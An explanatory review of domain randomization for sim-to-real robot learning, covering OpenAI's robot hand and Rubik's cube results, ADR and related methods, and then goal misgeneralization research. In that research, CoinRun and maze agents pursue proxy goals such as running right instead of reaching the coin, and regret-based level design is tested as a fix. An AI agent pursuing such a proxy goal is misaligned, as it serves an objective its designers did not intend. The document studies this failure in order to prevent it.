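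The team compared the methods on a robot arm that had to push a box with a hidden centre of mass to a target. On the real arm, DORAEMON's policies succeeded in 18 of 30 attempts and their version of OpenAI's ADR in 8. Policies trained on a fixed, very wide distribution never succeeded. The researchers think ADR widened its ranges too slowly to cover enough variation, so the result may reflect how much data ADR needs more than what it can achieve at OpenAI's scale. They report that randomizing the centre of mass alone was not enough for smooth pushing on the real arm. The researchers chose the final list of 17 parameters themselves, including friction and damping in the arm's joints.

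SimOpt trains a policy on the current distribution of simulation parameters, runs it a few times on the real robot, and runs it in simulation with many different parameter values. It then shifts the distribution towards the values whose simulated observations best match the real ones, and trains again. Chebotar and colleagues used this to teach one robot to open a drawer and another to put a peg hanging from a rope into a hole. For the peg task, they also tried a very wide distribution, but many of the resulting worlds had no solution because the peg was larger than the hole or the rope was too short. ADR is partly protected against this, because a boundary will not move outward if the policy always fails there.

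DROPO needs real movements to be recorded only once, and a person can provide them by guiding the arm by hand. It puts the simulator into a recorded state, repeats the recorded action with many different parameter values, and compares the range of outcomes with what really happened next. It then adjusts the mean and variance of each parameter to make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. For each parameter, the recordings must include movements that depend on it. Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki point out that an object's friction can't be inferred if the object never moves.

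The variances can partly compensate for a parameter missing from the list. DROPO has a setting for how much of the mismatch to attribute to measurement noise. If this is low, the method accounts for the rest by increasing the variances of the parameters it has, and in one test this compensated for an effect that the simulator lacked. But the method cannot identify the missing effect. If a cable dragged on the arm, for example, fitting might widen the range of masses. Engineers could at least treat a large mismatch that remains after fitting as a sign that something is missing. A spurious cue need not cause any mismatch, however, because a simulated cube can move just like the real one even when the colour of the wall reveals the answer.

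Language models can now do some of the expert's work too. In DrEureka, a system described by He and Xu, a language model writes both the reward function and the randomization settings. Its designs matched human ones, and a four-legged robot trained with them learned to balance on a yoga ball. A language model might suggest a feature that the engineers had forgotten, which the methods in the table cannot do, but the simulator would still have to be able to vary that feature.

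### Ranges in current practice

Like *SimVLA*, other recent systems use fixed, hand-written ranges. For example, *X-WBC* (2026), which describes a control model for humanoid robots, varies static friction from 0.3 to 1.6 and shifts the centre of mass by up to 7.5 centimetres forwards or backwards. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) trains its robot with the standard randomizations from Isaac Lab, a widely used simulation package. Ready-made lists save work, but teams that rely on the same list also share its omissions.

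The bicycle project also shows why independent draws are sometimes unsuitable. An object's dynamic friction, which acts while it slides, cannot exceed its static friction, which holds it in place. Isaac Lab's default method draws the two separately, then lowers the dynamic value if it exceeds the static one. This covers the possible combinations unevenly, so the team changed the sampling to make the coverage more even. ADR's product distribution cannot express such a constraint unless someone builds it into the formulas.

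Wider ranges are not always better. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three sets of ranges by how closely a walking robot followed a commanded forward speed. The typical error was 0.35 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.27 with wide ones and 0.20 with hand-tuned ones. The researchers attribute the larger error with wide ranges, compared with hand-tuned ones, to overcautious behaviour. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) similarly recommends reducing the uncertainty through system identification, which means fitting the simulator to measurements, and then randomizing what remains.

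In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) tested this advice on a simulated pendulum. A second simulator stood in for the real world. Its pendulum had a hidden mass of 2.0 and a hidden length of 1.5, while the training simulator initially assumed 1.0 for both. Rizvi and Tomar varied how many measurement runs they made on the hidden pendulum and how widely they randomized around the resulting estimate. Returns were negative, and values closer to zero were better.

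Without measurements or randomization, the agent's average return on the hidden pendulum was −771. Five measurement runs raised it to about −420 and ten to −344, after which more runs made little difference. Randomizing over the whole plausible range, which included the true values, gave −749 without measurements. With data from five or more runs, the agent did best without randomization. Wider randomization helped significantly only when the researchers made the initial assumptions much worse and allowed no measurements.

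A policy with memory might have gained more from the wide ranges. The pendulum was also unusually well suited to measurement, because the training simulator used the same equations as the hidden one and let the researchers vary the only two unknown quantities. Rizvi and Tomar therefore limit their conclusion to such cases. They expect randomization to be more useful when the simulator leaves out something that affects the real robot, such as slack in the gears or a delay.

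## What the robot hand experiments measured

A simulated robot hand differs from the real one in many ways at once. In OpenAI's Shadow Dexterous Hand, motors bend the fingers by pulling on tendons, but OpenAI's 2018 simulator turned the joints directly and treated every surface as rigid. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues measured how far randomization could make up for such errors. In 2019, OpenAI compared manually chosen randomization ranges with automatic domain randomization (ADR) on the same kind of hand, before turning to the Rubik's cube.

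### Turning a block

The hand had to turn a block in its palm to within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of a target orientation. It then received a new target. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets. The score was the number of targets reached.

Besides the scene's appearance, the simulator varied three groups of features:

- physics, such as friction (by up to 30% either way), masses (50%) and the size of the block (5%)
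- effects that the simulator lacked until the engineers added them, including slack in the drive, delayed commands, tracking markers that briefly vanish and small random pushes on the block
- noise in the measured positions of the fingertips and the block

Andrychowicz and colleagues trained one policy with all of this and four with something left out. They then tested each policy in ten trials on the real hand, alternating between policies so that any change in the hand would affect them all.

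| Left out of training | Mean successes | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.8 | 13 |
| Measurement noise | 15.1 | 8.5 |
| Randomized physics | 3.5 | 2 |
| Added unmodelled effects | 3.5 | 2 |
| All randomization | 1.1 | 0 |

Individual trials with full randomization ranged from 1 to 50 successes, so the difference between the first two rows could easily be chance. The drop to the third row is much clearer, since six of the ten fully randomized trials beat the best trial without randomized physics, which had 7 successes.

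The policy in the fourth row trained with varied friction, mass and size, but without slack, delays or random pushes. It did no better than a policy trained with fixed physics, which suggests how much an incomplete list of randomized effects can hurt performance. The result doesn't show which of the missing effects mattered. It also isn't direct evidence about effects the engineers had never thought of, since they could only remove effects they had already included.

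Measurement noise mattered more when the block was located by cameras instead of the more precise tracking markers. With cameras, leaving out the noise lowered the median from 11.5 to 3.5.

Training a robust policy took much longer. Without randomization, a policy learned the task with about 3 years of simulated experience, which took an hour and a half of computing. To perform equally well in the fully randomized simulator, it needed about 100 years of experience, which took 50 hours.

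The team also tried an octagonal prism and a sphere. With further training, the hand could turn the prism, but its median was only 5. It never managed more than a few rotations in a row with the sphere. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that this may be because they did not randomize the settings for rolling, or because a sphere is more sensitive to imperfections such as the screw holes in the hand. The edge of an object sometimes caught in these holes, which the simulated hand did not have.

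The team withheld some signals from the policy instead of randomizing them. The hand has pressure sensors in its fingertips, but their readings also depend on air pressure and temperature, which would have been hard to simulate. Withholding these readings kept the policy from relying on them, but also prevented it from using any helpful information they contained.

### The vision model

For the Rubik's cube, Akkaya and colleagues trained one vision model with manually chosen visual randomization and another with none. On simulated images, the model without randomization had a smaller error in estimating the cube's orientation, 3.95 degrees compared with 6.52. On real images, its error was 128.83 degrees, while the randomized model's was 7.81. Two orientations picked uniformly at random differ by about 126 degrees on average, so the unrandomized model did about as badly as guessing. Its position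 error also rose, from about 3 millimetres on simulated images to 69 on real ones.

A team that had tested only on simulated images might therefore have chosen the useless model. That model probably failed because real photographs contain colours, lighting and camera noise that a single fixed rendering style lacks, a difference Ye and colleagues call diversity shift. But the experiment removed all the visual randomization at once, so it can't separate the effects of diversity shift from those of broken correlations.

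Replacing the manual ranges with ADR made much less difference. After about the same training time, the ADR model's orientation error on real images was 7.48 degrees. Its error on simulated images was 15.76 degrees, partly because ADR had made those images so difficult.

### Manual ranges and ADR

Akkaya and colleagues used the block task again to compare control policies. They scored each policy over 500 simulated trials, using the manual randomization ranges from 2018, and over ten trials on the real hand.

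| Policy | Training | ADR entropy | Simulated mean | Real mean | Real median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual ranges | 13.8 days | At most −0.348 | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| ADR (Small) | 0.6 days | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ADR (Medium) | 4.4 days | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 | 2 |
| ADR (Large) | 13.8 days | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| ADR (XL) | Longer, at larger scale | 0.305 | 45.0 | 16.0 | 12.5 |
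| ADR (XXL) | Longer, at larger scale | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

The fair comparison is between the policy trained with manual ranges and ADR (Large), because both had the same training time, computing power and network. The manual policy did slightly better in simulation, where the test used the ranges it had been trained on. On the real hand, the manual policy averaged 2.7 successes, while ADR (Large) averaged 13.3.

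This is good evidence for ADR as a whole, but the comparison doesn't show how much each part of it contributed. ADR widened the ranges gradually and ended with wider ones. The entropies imply that its typical range was at least 1.6 times as wide as any the manual policy could handle. Its list of parameters was also longer and included some, such as tendon stiffness, that the 2018 settings lacked.

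Akkaya and colleagues also conclude from the table that higher entropy leads to better transfer. Entropy and transfer both increase across the ADR rows, but so does the amount of training. Small, Medium and Large are the same run at three different times. XL and XXL come from long runs with more computing power, and OpenAI trained its best policies over several months while changing the network, the simulated world and the training settings. Between XL and XXL, the entropy rose by 0.088, which makes the typical range about 9% wider, yet the mean on the real hand doubled, so the wider range is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

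One experiment separated entropy from training time, but only in simulation. The team trained policies from scratch with the ranges fixed at the Small, Medium, Large or XL widths, and compared them with a policy whose ranges grew under ADR. Policies with wider fixed ranges learned more slowly, and the ADR policy improved faster than all of them. This supports gradual widening as a training method. To measure how width affects transfer, the team would have had to give several policies equal training but different final widths, then test them all on the hand.

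### The same policy on a changed hand

In 2019, the team also reran the 2018 policy on the robot. It averaged 4.0 successes, down from 18.8, even though the task and the model of hand were the same.

The policy's drop in performance on the real hand must have come from the hand, its sensors or its control software, because a finished policy doesn't use the simulator when it runs on a real hand. The engineers had covered more of the fingertips with rubber, fitted a larger pulley in the wrist, upgraded the parts that tension the tendons and retuned the limits on motor force. With ten trials each, chance could explain such a large fall on the real hand, but probably doesn't. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the policy did worse because both the hand and the simulation had changed, but the new simulation can help explain only the fall in the policy's simulated score, from 43.4 to 33.8.

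None of these changes would have mattered much to a person holding the block. For the policy, either a listed feature had moved outside its range or an unlisted one had changed. The extra rubber could have done both, because it affects friction, which the 2018 training varied, and fingertip shape, which it did not. Nobody tested the changes one at a time, so the results can't be used to distinguish between these explanations. They do show that a policy can transfer well to one real hand but not to a slightly different one.

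Retraining in the updated simulator with the old ranges didn't solve the problem, since the manual policy trained that way achieved only 2.7 successes. ADR (Large) achieved 13.3 on the changed hand, though nobody had retuned its ranges for the new parts. Its wider ranges or longer list of randomized parameters must have covered at least some of what had changed.

Correcting the simulator could also help a great deal. The team tested its improved model of the fingers, which added tendons and pulleys, on a Rubik's cube with only two turning faces. A policy trained in the old simulation averaged 4.8 face turns on the real hand, and one trained in the new simulation averaged 14.3.

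### Solving the Rubik's cube

To make trials comparable, the researchers gave the hand a solved cube and had it carry out the same scramble every time. This is as hard for the hand as solving a scrambled cube, and it avoids setup mistakes. The full sequence had 43 moves, with 26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube. The researchers counted 22 moves as half a scramble. If the hand completed all 43, it could continue up to 50.

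In most trials, a cube with built-in sensors reported the angles of its faces, while cameras tracked its position and orientation. The trials in the last row of the table used a cube with a corner cut from each centre sticker, and the system estimated the face angles from camera images too.

| Policy | Face angles from | Mean successes | Half scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual ranges, two weeks | Sensors | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
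| ADR, two weeks | Sensors | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR (XL) | Sensors | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| ADR (XXL) | Sensors | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| ADR (XXL) | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

Each row summarizes ten trials, so the 20% for full scrambles means two successes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 3% and 56%. Another trial ended at 42 moves, one move short, and two of the six successful half scrambles ended at exactly 22. The sequence was demanding, since no position of the cube needs more than 26 quarter turns and almost all need fewer.

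The matched comparison is much less impressive here than for the block. After two weeks of training, neither the manual policy nor the ADR policy completed half a scramble. The policies that did had trained for months, and the Rubik's cube policy had accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience. XL and XXL had nearly the same entropy (0.467 and 0.479), so more variety can hardly explain the difference between them.

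A standard program, Kociemba's solver, chose the moves. Design News' *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* describes the resulting dispute, in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accused OpenAI of overstating its achievement, mainly because an existing algorithm had solved the puzzle. Akkaya and colleagues did name the algorithm in their announcement and say that it picked the steps. The announcement's headline 60% success rate applies only to scrambles that take 15 face turns to undo, with sensors in the cube.

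### Learning about the hand during a trial

OpenAI expected policies with memory to work out the physics of their environment while acting in it. In 2018, a policy with memory had a median of 13 successes on the real hand, while one without memory had 3.5 and often got stuck. The trials took place at different times, and repairs between tests often changed the robot, so this comparison is weaker than the one with alternating trials. In a simulator without randomization, policies with and without memory learned the task equally well.

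Akkaya and colleagues studied the effect more closely in 10,000 simulated trials in which the policy only had to flip the cube. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds, and failures were most common at the start. Both results would be expected if the policy needed a few seconds to learn how its particular cube and hand behaved.

But a policy might also speed up because the cube had settled into a better position. The researchers therefore erased the policy's memory after the tenth and thirtieth flips while leaving the cube, the hand and the physics unchanged. The next flip took longer, and the policy then sped up again. The delay was shorter than at the start of a trial, which suggests that position accounts for part of the initial slowness and memory for another part. However, the policy had previously had an empty memory only at the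 start of an episode, so having one in the middle of a manipulation was also unfamiliar.

When the researchers suddenly changed the physics but kept the policy's memory, the policy failed more often than after a memory reset. It probably briefly kept making movements that suited the old physics.

Another test disabled a randomly chosen joint. When the joint was stuck from the beginning, the policy became faster and more reliable over all 50 flips, though it never did as well as with a working hand. When the joint failed partway through, failures jumped and then declined, but the policy never quite did as well as when the joint had been stuck from the start. It may have kept relying on what it had learned about the intact hand, or it may have had less time to adapt.

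### Reading the policy's memory

The team also looked for physical information in the memory. They recorded its contents in many simulated worlds and trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict from these recordings whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. In new worlds, the probe's accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing when an episode began and rose above 80% within a few seconds. Andrychowicz and colleagues had found much the same for the block in 2018.

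The Rubik's cube policy stored less about mass than the block policy did, and its accuracy for mass was only 50% to 60%. Akkaya and colleagues think this is because the block policy tossed the block around, which made weight matter more, while the Rubik's cube policy moved the cube carefully to keep its faces aligned.

A finer probe sorted the cube into eight size classes. Random guessing would leave 3 bits of uncertainty about the class. The probe's uncertainty eventually settled at about 2 bits, equivalent to guessing among four equally likely classes. The policy seems to have kept a rough estimate of the cube's size, which may have been enough for the task.

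Probes for block size were also more accurate on policies with higher ADR entropy, rising from 68% for Small to 83% for XL. These policies had also trained for longer, which may explain some of the difference, as with real-world success. More generally, a probe shows that information is present in the memory, but not that the policy uses it. The erased-memory test provides some evidence of use, because losing the contents changes behaviour. Probes also need labels, so the researchers could test whether the memory recorded size, mass or gravity, which were named settings in the simulator, but not a feature that nobody had identified.

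### A glove, a blanket and a toy giraffe

In more informal tests on the real hand, the researchers put a rubber glove on it, tied fingers together, covered the hand and cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe while the robot worked on the Rubik's cube. They report that the hand could still perform several flips and face turns under each condition. According to the announcement, it managed most of the conditions, "though not at peak performance".

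OpenAI published no success rates for these tests, so they can't show how much the disturbances reduced performance or whether ADR helped. The disturbances also resembled variations used in training. A glove changes friction, which ADR varied along with some of the hand's geometry, and a prod from a plush giraffe resembles the random forces that the simulator applied to the cube. The tests make it less likely that the policy depended on one exact set of physical conditions, but they are weaker evidence about changes unlike those varied in training.

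### Later hands

In *DeXtreme*, Handa, Allshire and colleagues at NVIDIA (2022) repeated the comparison between ADR and manual ranges on a cheaper, four-fingered hand. They ran ten trials on each of three days, using only cameras to track the cube. The ADR policy averaged 27.8, 26.6 and 20.8 successes on the three days. The policy with manual ranges averaged 14.8, 11.9 and 10.0, and it tended to get stuck in positions that the ADR policy could escape. The ADR policy trained for two and a half days, whereas the manual policy stopped improving after about 32 hours. Despite this difference, the result makes it less likely that ADR's advantage was specific to OpenAI's hand or simulator.

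Both approaches remain in use. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) trains policies on NVIDIA's version of the task with ADR and measures the variety of worlds in nats per dimension, as OpenAI did. *DexMimicAnything* (2026) uses manually set ranges for a robot hand and increases some disturbances on a fixed schedule rather than when the policy improves.

A robot hand can now learn to solve a cube without randomized simulation. In *FINGR*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on 435 successful turns that a person performed by controlling the robot's fingers with a motion-capture glove. Their system solved ten out of ten scrambled cubes in an average of 137 seconds. The task was easier than OpenAI's in several respects. The cube was the smaller 2×2×2 version and carried tracking markers, and the robot could put it on a table to change its grip. As in OpenAI's system, a solver chose the moves.

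### The goal was an input

OpenAI's control policies received numbers rather than camera images. These included the positions of the fingertips and the object, the difference between the object's current and target orientations and, for the Rubik's cube, target angles for the faces. An odd background colour could cause errors in the vision model, but the policy could not use the colour directly as a cue.

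The policy therefore received the intended goal as an input, and in training the simulator chose a new target whenever the hand reached the previous one. The policy was rewarded for getting closer to the target, with a bonus for reaching it and a penalty for dropping the object. A policy that ignored the target and kept turning the block to the same side would have received little reward. By contrast, nothing that Langosco and colleagues' video-game agent observed specified that it should collect the coin, and running to the end of the level had been rewarded just as well.

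The robot's mistakes are consistent with the policy following its targets. When it turned the wrong face of the Rubik's cube, the best policies usually turned that face back before continuing with the original move. But the experiments measured skill under physical variation. The researchers changed the friction, the fingers or the contents of the policy's memory and counted how many targets the hand still reached. None of these trials tested whether the policy had learned a wrong goal. That would have required finding something that accompanied reaching the target in training and then separating the two.

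## Whether randomization changes the goal an agent learns

OpenAI's robot hand received its target as an input, but many agents have to learn their goal from reward alone. An incidental feature can then affect which goal they learn as well as how skilfully they act. The video-game agent that ran past its coin was playing CoinRun, a simple game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test agents on unfamiliar levels. The character starts at the far left of each level and dies if it hits an obstacle. Its only reward comes from reaching a coin at the far right.

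### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels of the game CoinRun. The layouts and obstacles varied, but the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers later put the coin in random reachable places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The variety of layouts didn't prevent this, because running right led to the coin in every training level.

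Agents trained with a randomly placed coin in just 2% of levels ran past the coin much less often, and larger percentages reduced these failures further. Langosco and colleagues plot the failure rates but don't state the numbers.

How often an agent collects the coin is a misleading measure of its goal, because an agent that runs right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, an agent trained with the coin always on the right collected 59.13% of the moved coins, while a baseline that only moved right collected 55.50%. The trained agent may have collected more only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues allowed for accidental successes by measuring how often an agent would pass through an invisible coin. Even the agents trained without any moved coins missed the real coin less often than an invisible one,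 so the real coin seems to have had some influence on them.

These figures also suggest that a small difference in reward was enough to change what the agents pursued. If a policy of running right collects 55.5% of moved coins, and 2% of levels have a moved coin, then a perfect coin-seeker's average success rate is higher than that policy's by at most 0.02 × 44.5, or about 0.9 percentage points.

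Agents can also learn to go to the coin when it doesn't appear everywhere in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* repeats the experiment with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the resulting agents went to coins elsewhere too. Langosco and colleagues found a more persistent cue in a maze where a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese. In training, they placed the cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner, and the agent kept using location as a cue until this region was quite large.

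### Running right or reaching the wall

An agent that runs to the end of every level might be heading for the wall or moving right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. In all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

The agent's network also has a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the policy. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. The network had therefore learned two substitutes for the coin, the wall in the critic and running right in the policy. If designers had suspected the wall and randomized only its appearance, the policy would probably have kept running right.

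Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test for distinguishing a wrong goal from a lost skill. It compares the probability of the agent's path if the agent were pursuing some goal with the path's probability under an arbitrary rule for choosing moves. In a trial on artificial paths in a small grid, a path to the goal's old location had a probability above 99.9% of coming from a goal-directed agent, compared with about 7% for a path that wandered at random. The test requires a list of possible goals and quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

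### Levels that tell two goals apart

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied how an agent can learn the right goal when levels with a moved coin are very rare. The true goal is the reward function the designers intend, and a proxy goal is a different reward function that calls for similar behaviour in most training levels but very different behaviour in some new ones. In CoinRun, the true goal is to collect the coin and the proxy goal is to move right.

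Let V(π; θ) be the expected return of policy π in level θ under the true goal. The policy's regret is the gap between this and the best return that any policy could expect there:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Suppose a mouse is ten steps from a piece of cheese worth a reward of 1, with a discount factor of 0.999. The best possible return is 0.999⁹, or about 0.991. A mouse that goes to an empty corner and stays there gets no reward, so its regret is about 0.991. If walls surround the cheese, no policy can reach it, so every policy has zero regret.

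A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal earns a true return more than C below the best possible. If the true goal is to reach the cheese and the proxy goal is to reach the corner, a maze with cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, while most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

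Abdel Sadek and colleagues use α for the share of distinguishing levels in training and β for their share in deployment. They assume that all other levels are non-distinguishing. Goal misgeneralization is most worrying when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

### Why a high average return permits the proxy goal

Domain randomization aims for the highest average return, but in practice training stops at a policy somewhat below the maximum, say within ε of it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if all returns lie between 0 and 1 and α ≤ ε, there is a policy π for which

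V(π; training) ≥ max_π′ V(π′; training) − ε

V(π; deployment) < max_π′ V(π′; deployment) − βC

This policy is nearly optimal in training, but in deployment it pursues the proxy goal perfectly and loses more than βC of the true return.

The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy goal in every level and loses more than C in every distinguishing level. The policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most the whole return of 1 in the others, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is no greater than ε. If 1% of training levels and all deployment levels are distinguishing, and C is 0.9, the policy loses at most 0.01 on average in training and more than 0.9 in deployment.

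The theorem shows that training could return such a policy, but not that it will. The policy that training finds also depends on what the network learns most easily, which the theorem doesn't account for. The CoinRun agents learned to seek the coin even though they would have lost very little reward by running right instead.

A policy that loses more than C in every distinguishing level loses more than αC on average. If αC is at least ε, the policy cannot be within ε of the maximum average return, so average return is enough to rule it out. Designers can meet this condition by making distinguishing levels more common (raising α) or by training the policy closer to the optimum (lowering ε).

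### Why a low maximum regret rules it out

Suppose instead that an adversary examines each policy and picks the distribution of levels on which its expected regret is greatest. The minimax regret objective is to find the policy for which this greatest regret is as small as possible. Writing Λ for any distribution over the available levels, a policy π is within ε of this objective if

max_Λ G(π; Λ) ≤ min_π′ max_Λ G(π′; Λ) + ε

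Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that every such policy satisfies

V(π; deployment) ≥ max_π′ V(π′; deployment) − ε

This result does not depend on the share α. The proof assumes that the policy can observe the whole level, so a single policy could act optimally in every level, with no regret. Any policy within ε of the objective's optimum therefore has an expected regret of at most ε on every distribution, including the deployment distribution. A policy that ignores the cheese is excluded however rare distinguishing levels are, because it would have a large regret in even one of them.

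Being within ε of the best worst case is much more demanding than being within ε of the best average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that only policies within ε of minimax regret are within ε of optimal on every possible distribution. The guarantee therefore comes close to restating what designers want. It is useful in practice because designers can search for levels with high regret, where the policy is failing at something it could do.

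The guarantee weakens gradually if the adversary is imperfect. If the adversary always finds levels whose regret is within η of the maximum, the possible loss in deployment rises from ε to ε + η.

The minimax regret guarantee can weaken much more if the policy cannot observe everything that matters. Suppose that some levels have cheese behind one of two identical doors and that opening the wrong door ends the episode. Every policy then has a regret of at least about 0.5 in the worse of the two cases. A policy could have a regret of 0.4 in every other level and still meet the minimax objective. If deployment contains only those other levels, the guarantee allows an unnecessary loss of up to about 0.5 + ε. Hidden friction could cause the same problem for a robot.

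*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that learning can stall for this reason. Once the agent's regret is within the minimax bound on all levels, the adversary picks only levels where regret can't be reduced further, even though the agent could still improve on others. The paper proposes a stricter objective, under which the agent keeps learning on those other levels, and an algorithm for it called ReMiDi. In the paper's experiments, agents trained with ReMiDi kept learning where ordinary minimax regret training had stalled.

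### Three maze tasks

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested average-return and regret-based training on three tasks in 13-by-13 mazes with randomly placed walls. In each task, they mixed ordinary training levels with a share α of levels designed to be distinguishing. They tested α at 0%, at values from 0.001% to 10%, and at 100%. For domain randomization, the simulator drew new mazes from this fixed mixture throughout training. The last column of the table gives the approximate share at which domain randomization began to produce agents that pursued the true goal.

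| Task | True goal | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese placed at random | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

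In Keys and Chests, opening a chest uses up a key. Keys are scarce in the ordinary levels, so a habit of collecting every key does little harm. When there are ten keys and only three chests, an agent with the same habit wastes time on keys it will never need.

The researchers checked that the agents had learned a wrong goal and were not just incompetent. Agents that scored poorly in distinguishing levels still did well in ordinary ones. In the distinguishing levels, they went to the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use.

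The 2% that greatly improved the CoinRun agents would therefore not have been enough in two of these tasks. The threshold can also change within a task. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers gave the agent six copies of the map showing the dish's position but only one of the map showing the cheese's, to make the dish the easier cue. With only one copy of each map, domain randomization was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were very rare.

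Longer training helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, domain randomization gradually overcame the proxy goal as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. This is what the theorem would suggest, since more training should bring the policy closer to the optimum. With smaller shares of distinguishing levels, however, domain randomization did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

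### Searching for levels with high regret

A real adversary can't check every possible level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two methods that approximate one by keeping a store of 4,096 levels where the policy seems to have high regret. The simpler method, a version of prioritized level replay (PLR), switches at random between two operations:

- It draws new levels from the training distribution and runs the policy in them without training on the results. Levels with high estimated regret replace those with lower regret in the store.
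- It takes levels from the store, trains the policy on them and updates their regret estimates.

After training on a group of stored levels, ACCEL also makes twelve small random edits to each, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position. It then estimates the policy's regret in the edited levels and stores those with the highest estimates. In the main experiments, the edits never moved the cheese or the dish, or changed the number of keys and chests. They could therefore turn one distinguishing level into many similar ones, but they couldn't create a distinguishing level from one that wasn't.

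Neither method requires knowing the proxy goal. If the mouse always runs to the corner, it has low regret in mazes with cheese there and high regret in mazes with reachable cheese elsewhere. The store fills with these high-regret mazes, and the policy then gets much of its training in mazes where running to the corner earns no reward.

In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods learned the true goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. The best combination was ACCEL with exact regret calculations, which was robust in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested.

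At the smallest of these shares, one level in 100,000 came from the distinguishing generator. The published settings imply about 6,100 rounds of training in each cheese task, with 256 mazes running in parallel. If each maze in a round was new, domain randomization trained on about 1.6 million mazes. Only about 16 of them would have come from the distinguishing generator, and each would have been used in just one round. ACCEL would have drawn about as many new mazes, but it could store the distinguishing ones, train on them repeatedly and make variants of them.

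Regret-based training took about twice as long because it also evaluates the agent on levels that aren't used for training. The extra computation is unlikely to explain its advantage in Cheese on a Dish, since domain randomization still did worse there with more than seven times its usual training.

The researchers put the cheese in 122 different positions in one maze layout. Better methods generally produced agents that could reach it in more of these positions, but some agents still failed in some of them.

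Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried choosing the levels with the lowest return, and the agents did badly even in ordinary levels. In Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the stored mazes had cheese that the mouse could not reach, compared with about 18% of ordinary training mazes. Mazes with unreachable cheese have the lowest possible return, but the agent learns nothing from them. Their regret is zero, so a search for high regret avoids them.

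### When the estimate of regret is wrong

Regret depends on the best possible return, which is usually unknown. For their exact calculations, Abdel Sadek and colleagues solved each maze with a separate program. In the cheese tasks, the program only had to find the shortest path. In Keys and Chests, it compared 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests. No such program exists for most tasks, so they also tested an estimate based on the agent's own experience:

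estimated regret = highest return achieved so far in the level − current average return

This estimate works only if the agent has done well in the level at least once. Suppose a level has three chests and the agent has never opened more than one, because it spends its time collecting keys. If it opens one chest in every attempt, its estimated regret is close to zero, as if it had nothing left to learn, although it could have opened two more.

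In the cheese tasks, the regret estimate was accurate enough for PLR and ACCEL to choose distinguishing levels disproportionately often. In Keys and Chests it was too inaccurate, and ACCEL did worse than plain domain randomization. An agent is unlikely to open several chests by luck when the maze has only three, so the estimate tends to be too low in the levels that would reveal the wrong goal. Lucky successes are more common in ordinary levels, which have ten chests. The researchers think ACCEL's greater flexibility became a disadvantage here because the misleading estimates hurt it more than PLR. Domain randomization ignores regret, so it kept training on distinguishing levels at their original rate.

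Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a second policy to find the best return, or using a critic's predictions. The CoinRun results are a reason for caution about critics, because the critic there assigned value to the end of the level and not to the coin. An estimate based on it could have missed the regret of an agent that ran past the coin.

### What the level space and the reward must provide

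When the training distribution contained no distinguishing levels, PLR had none to store and failed. The main version of ACCEL also failed, because its edits could not create any. The researchers then tried a version of ACCEL whose edits could put the cheese in a random position, or switch between many keys and many chests. This version filled its store with distinguishing levels even though the training distribution contained none, and learned the true goal.

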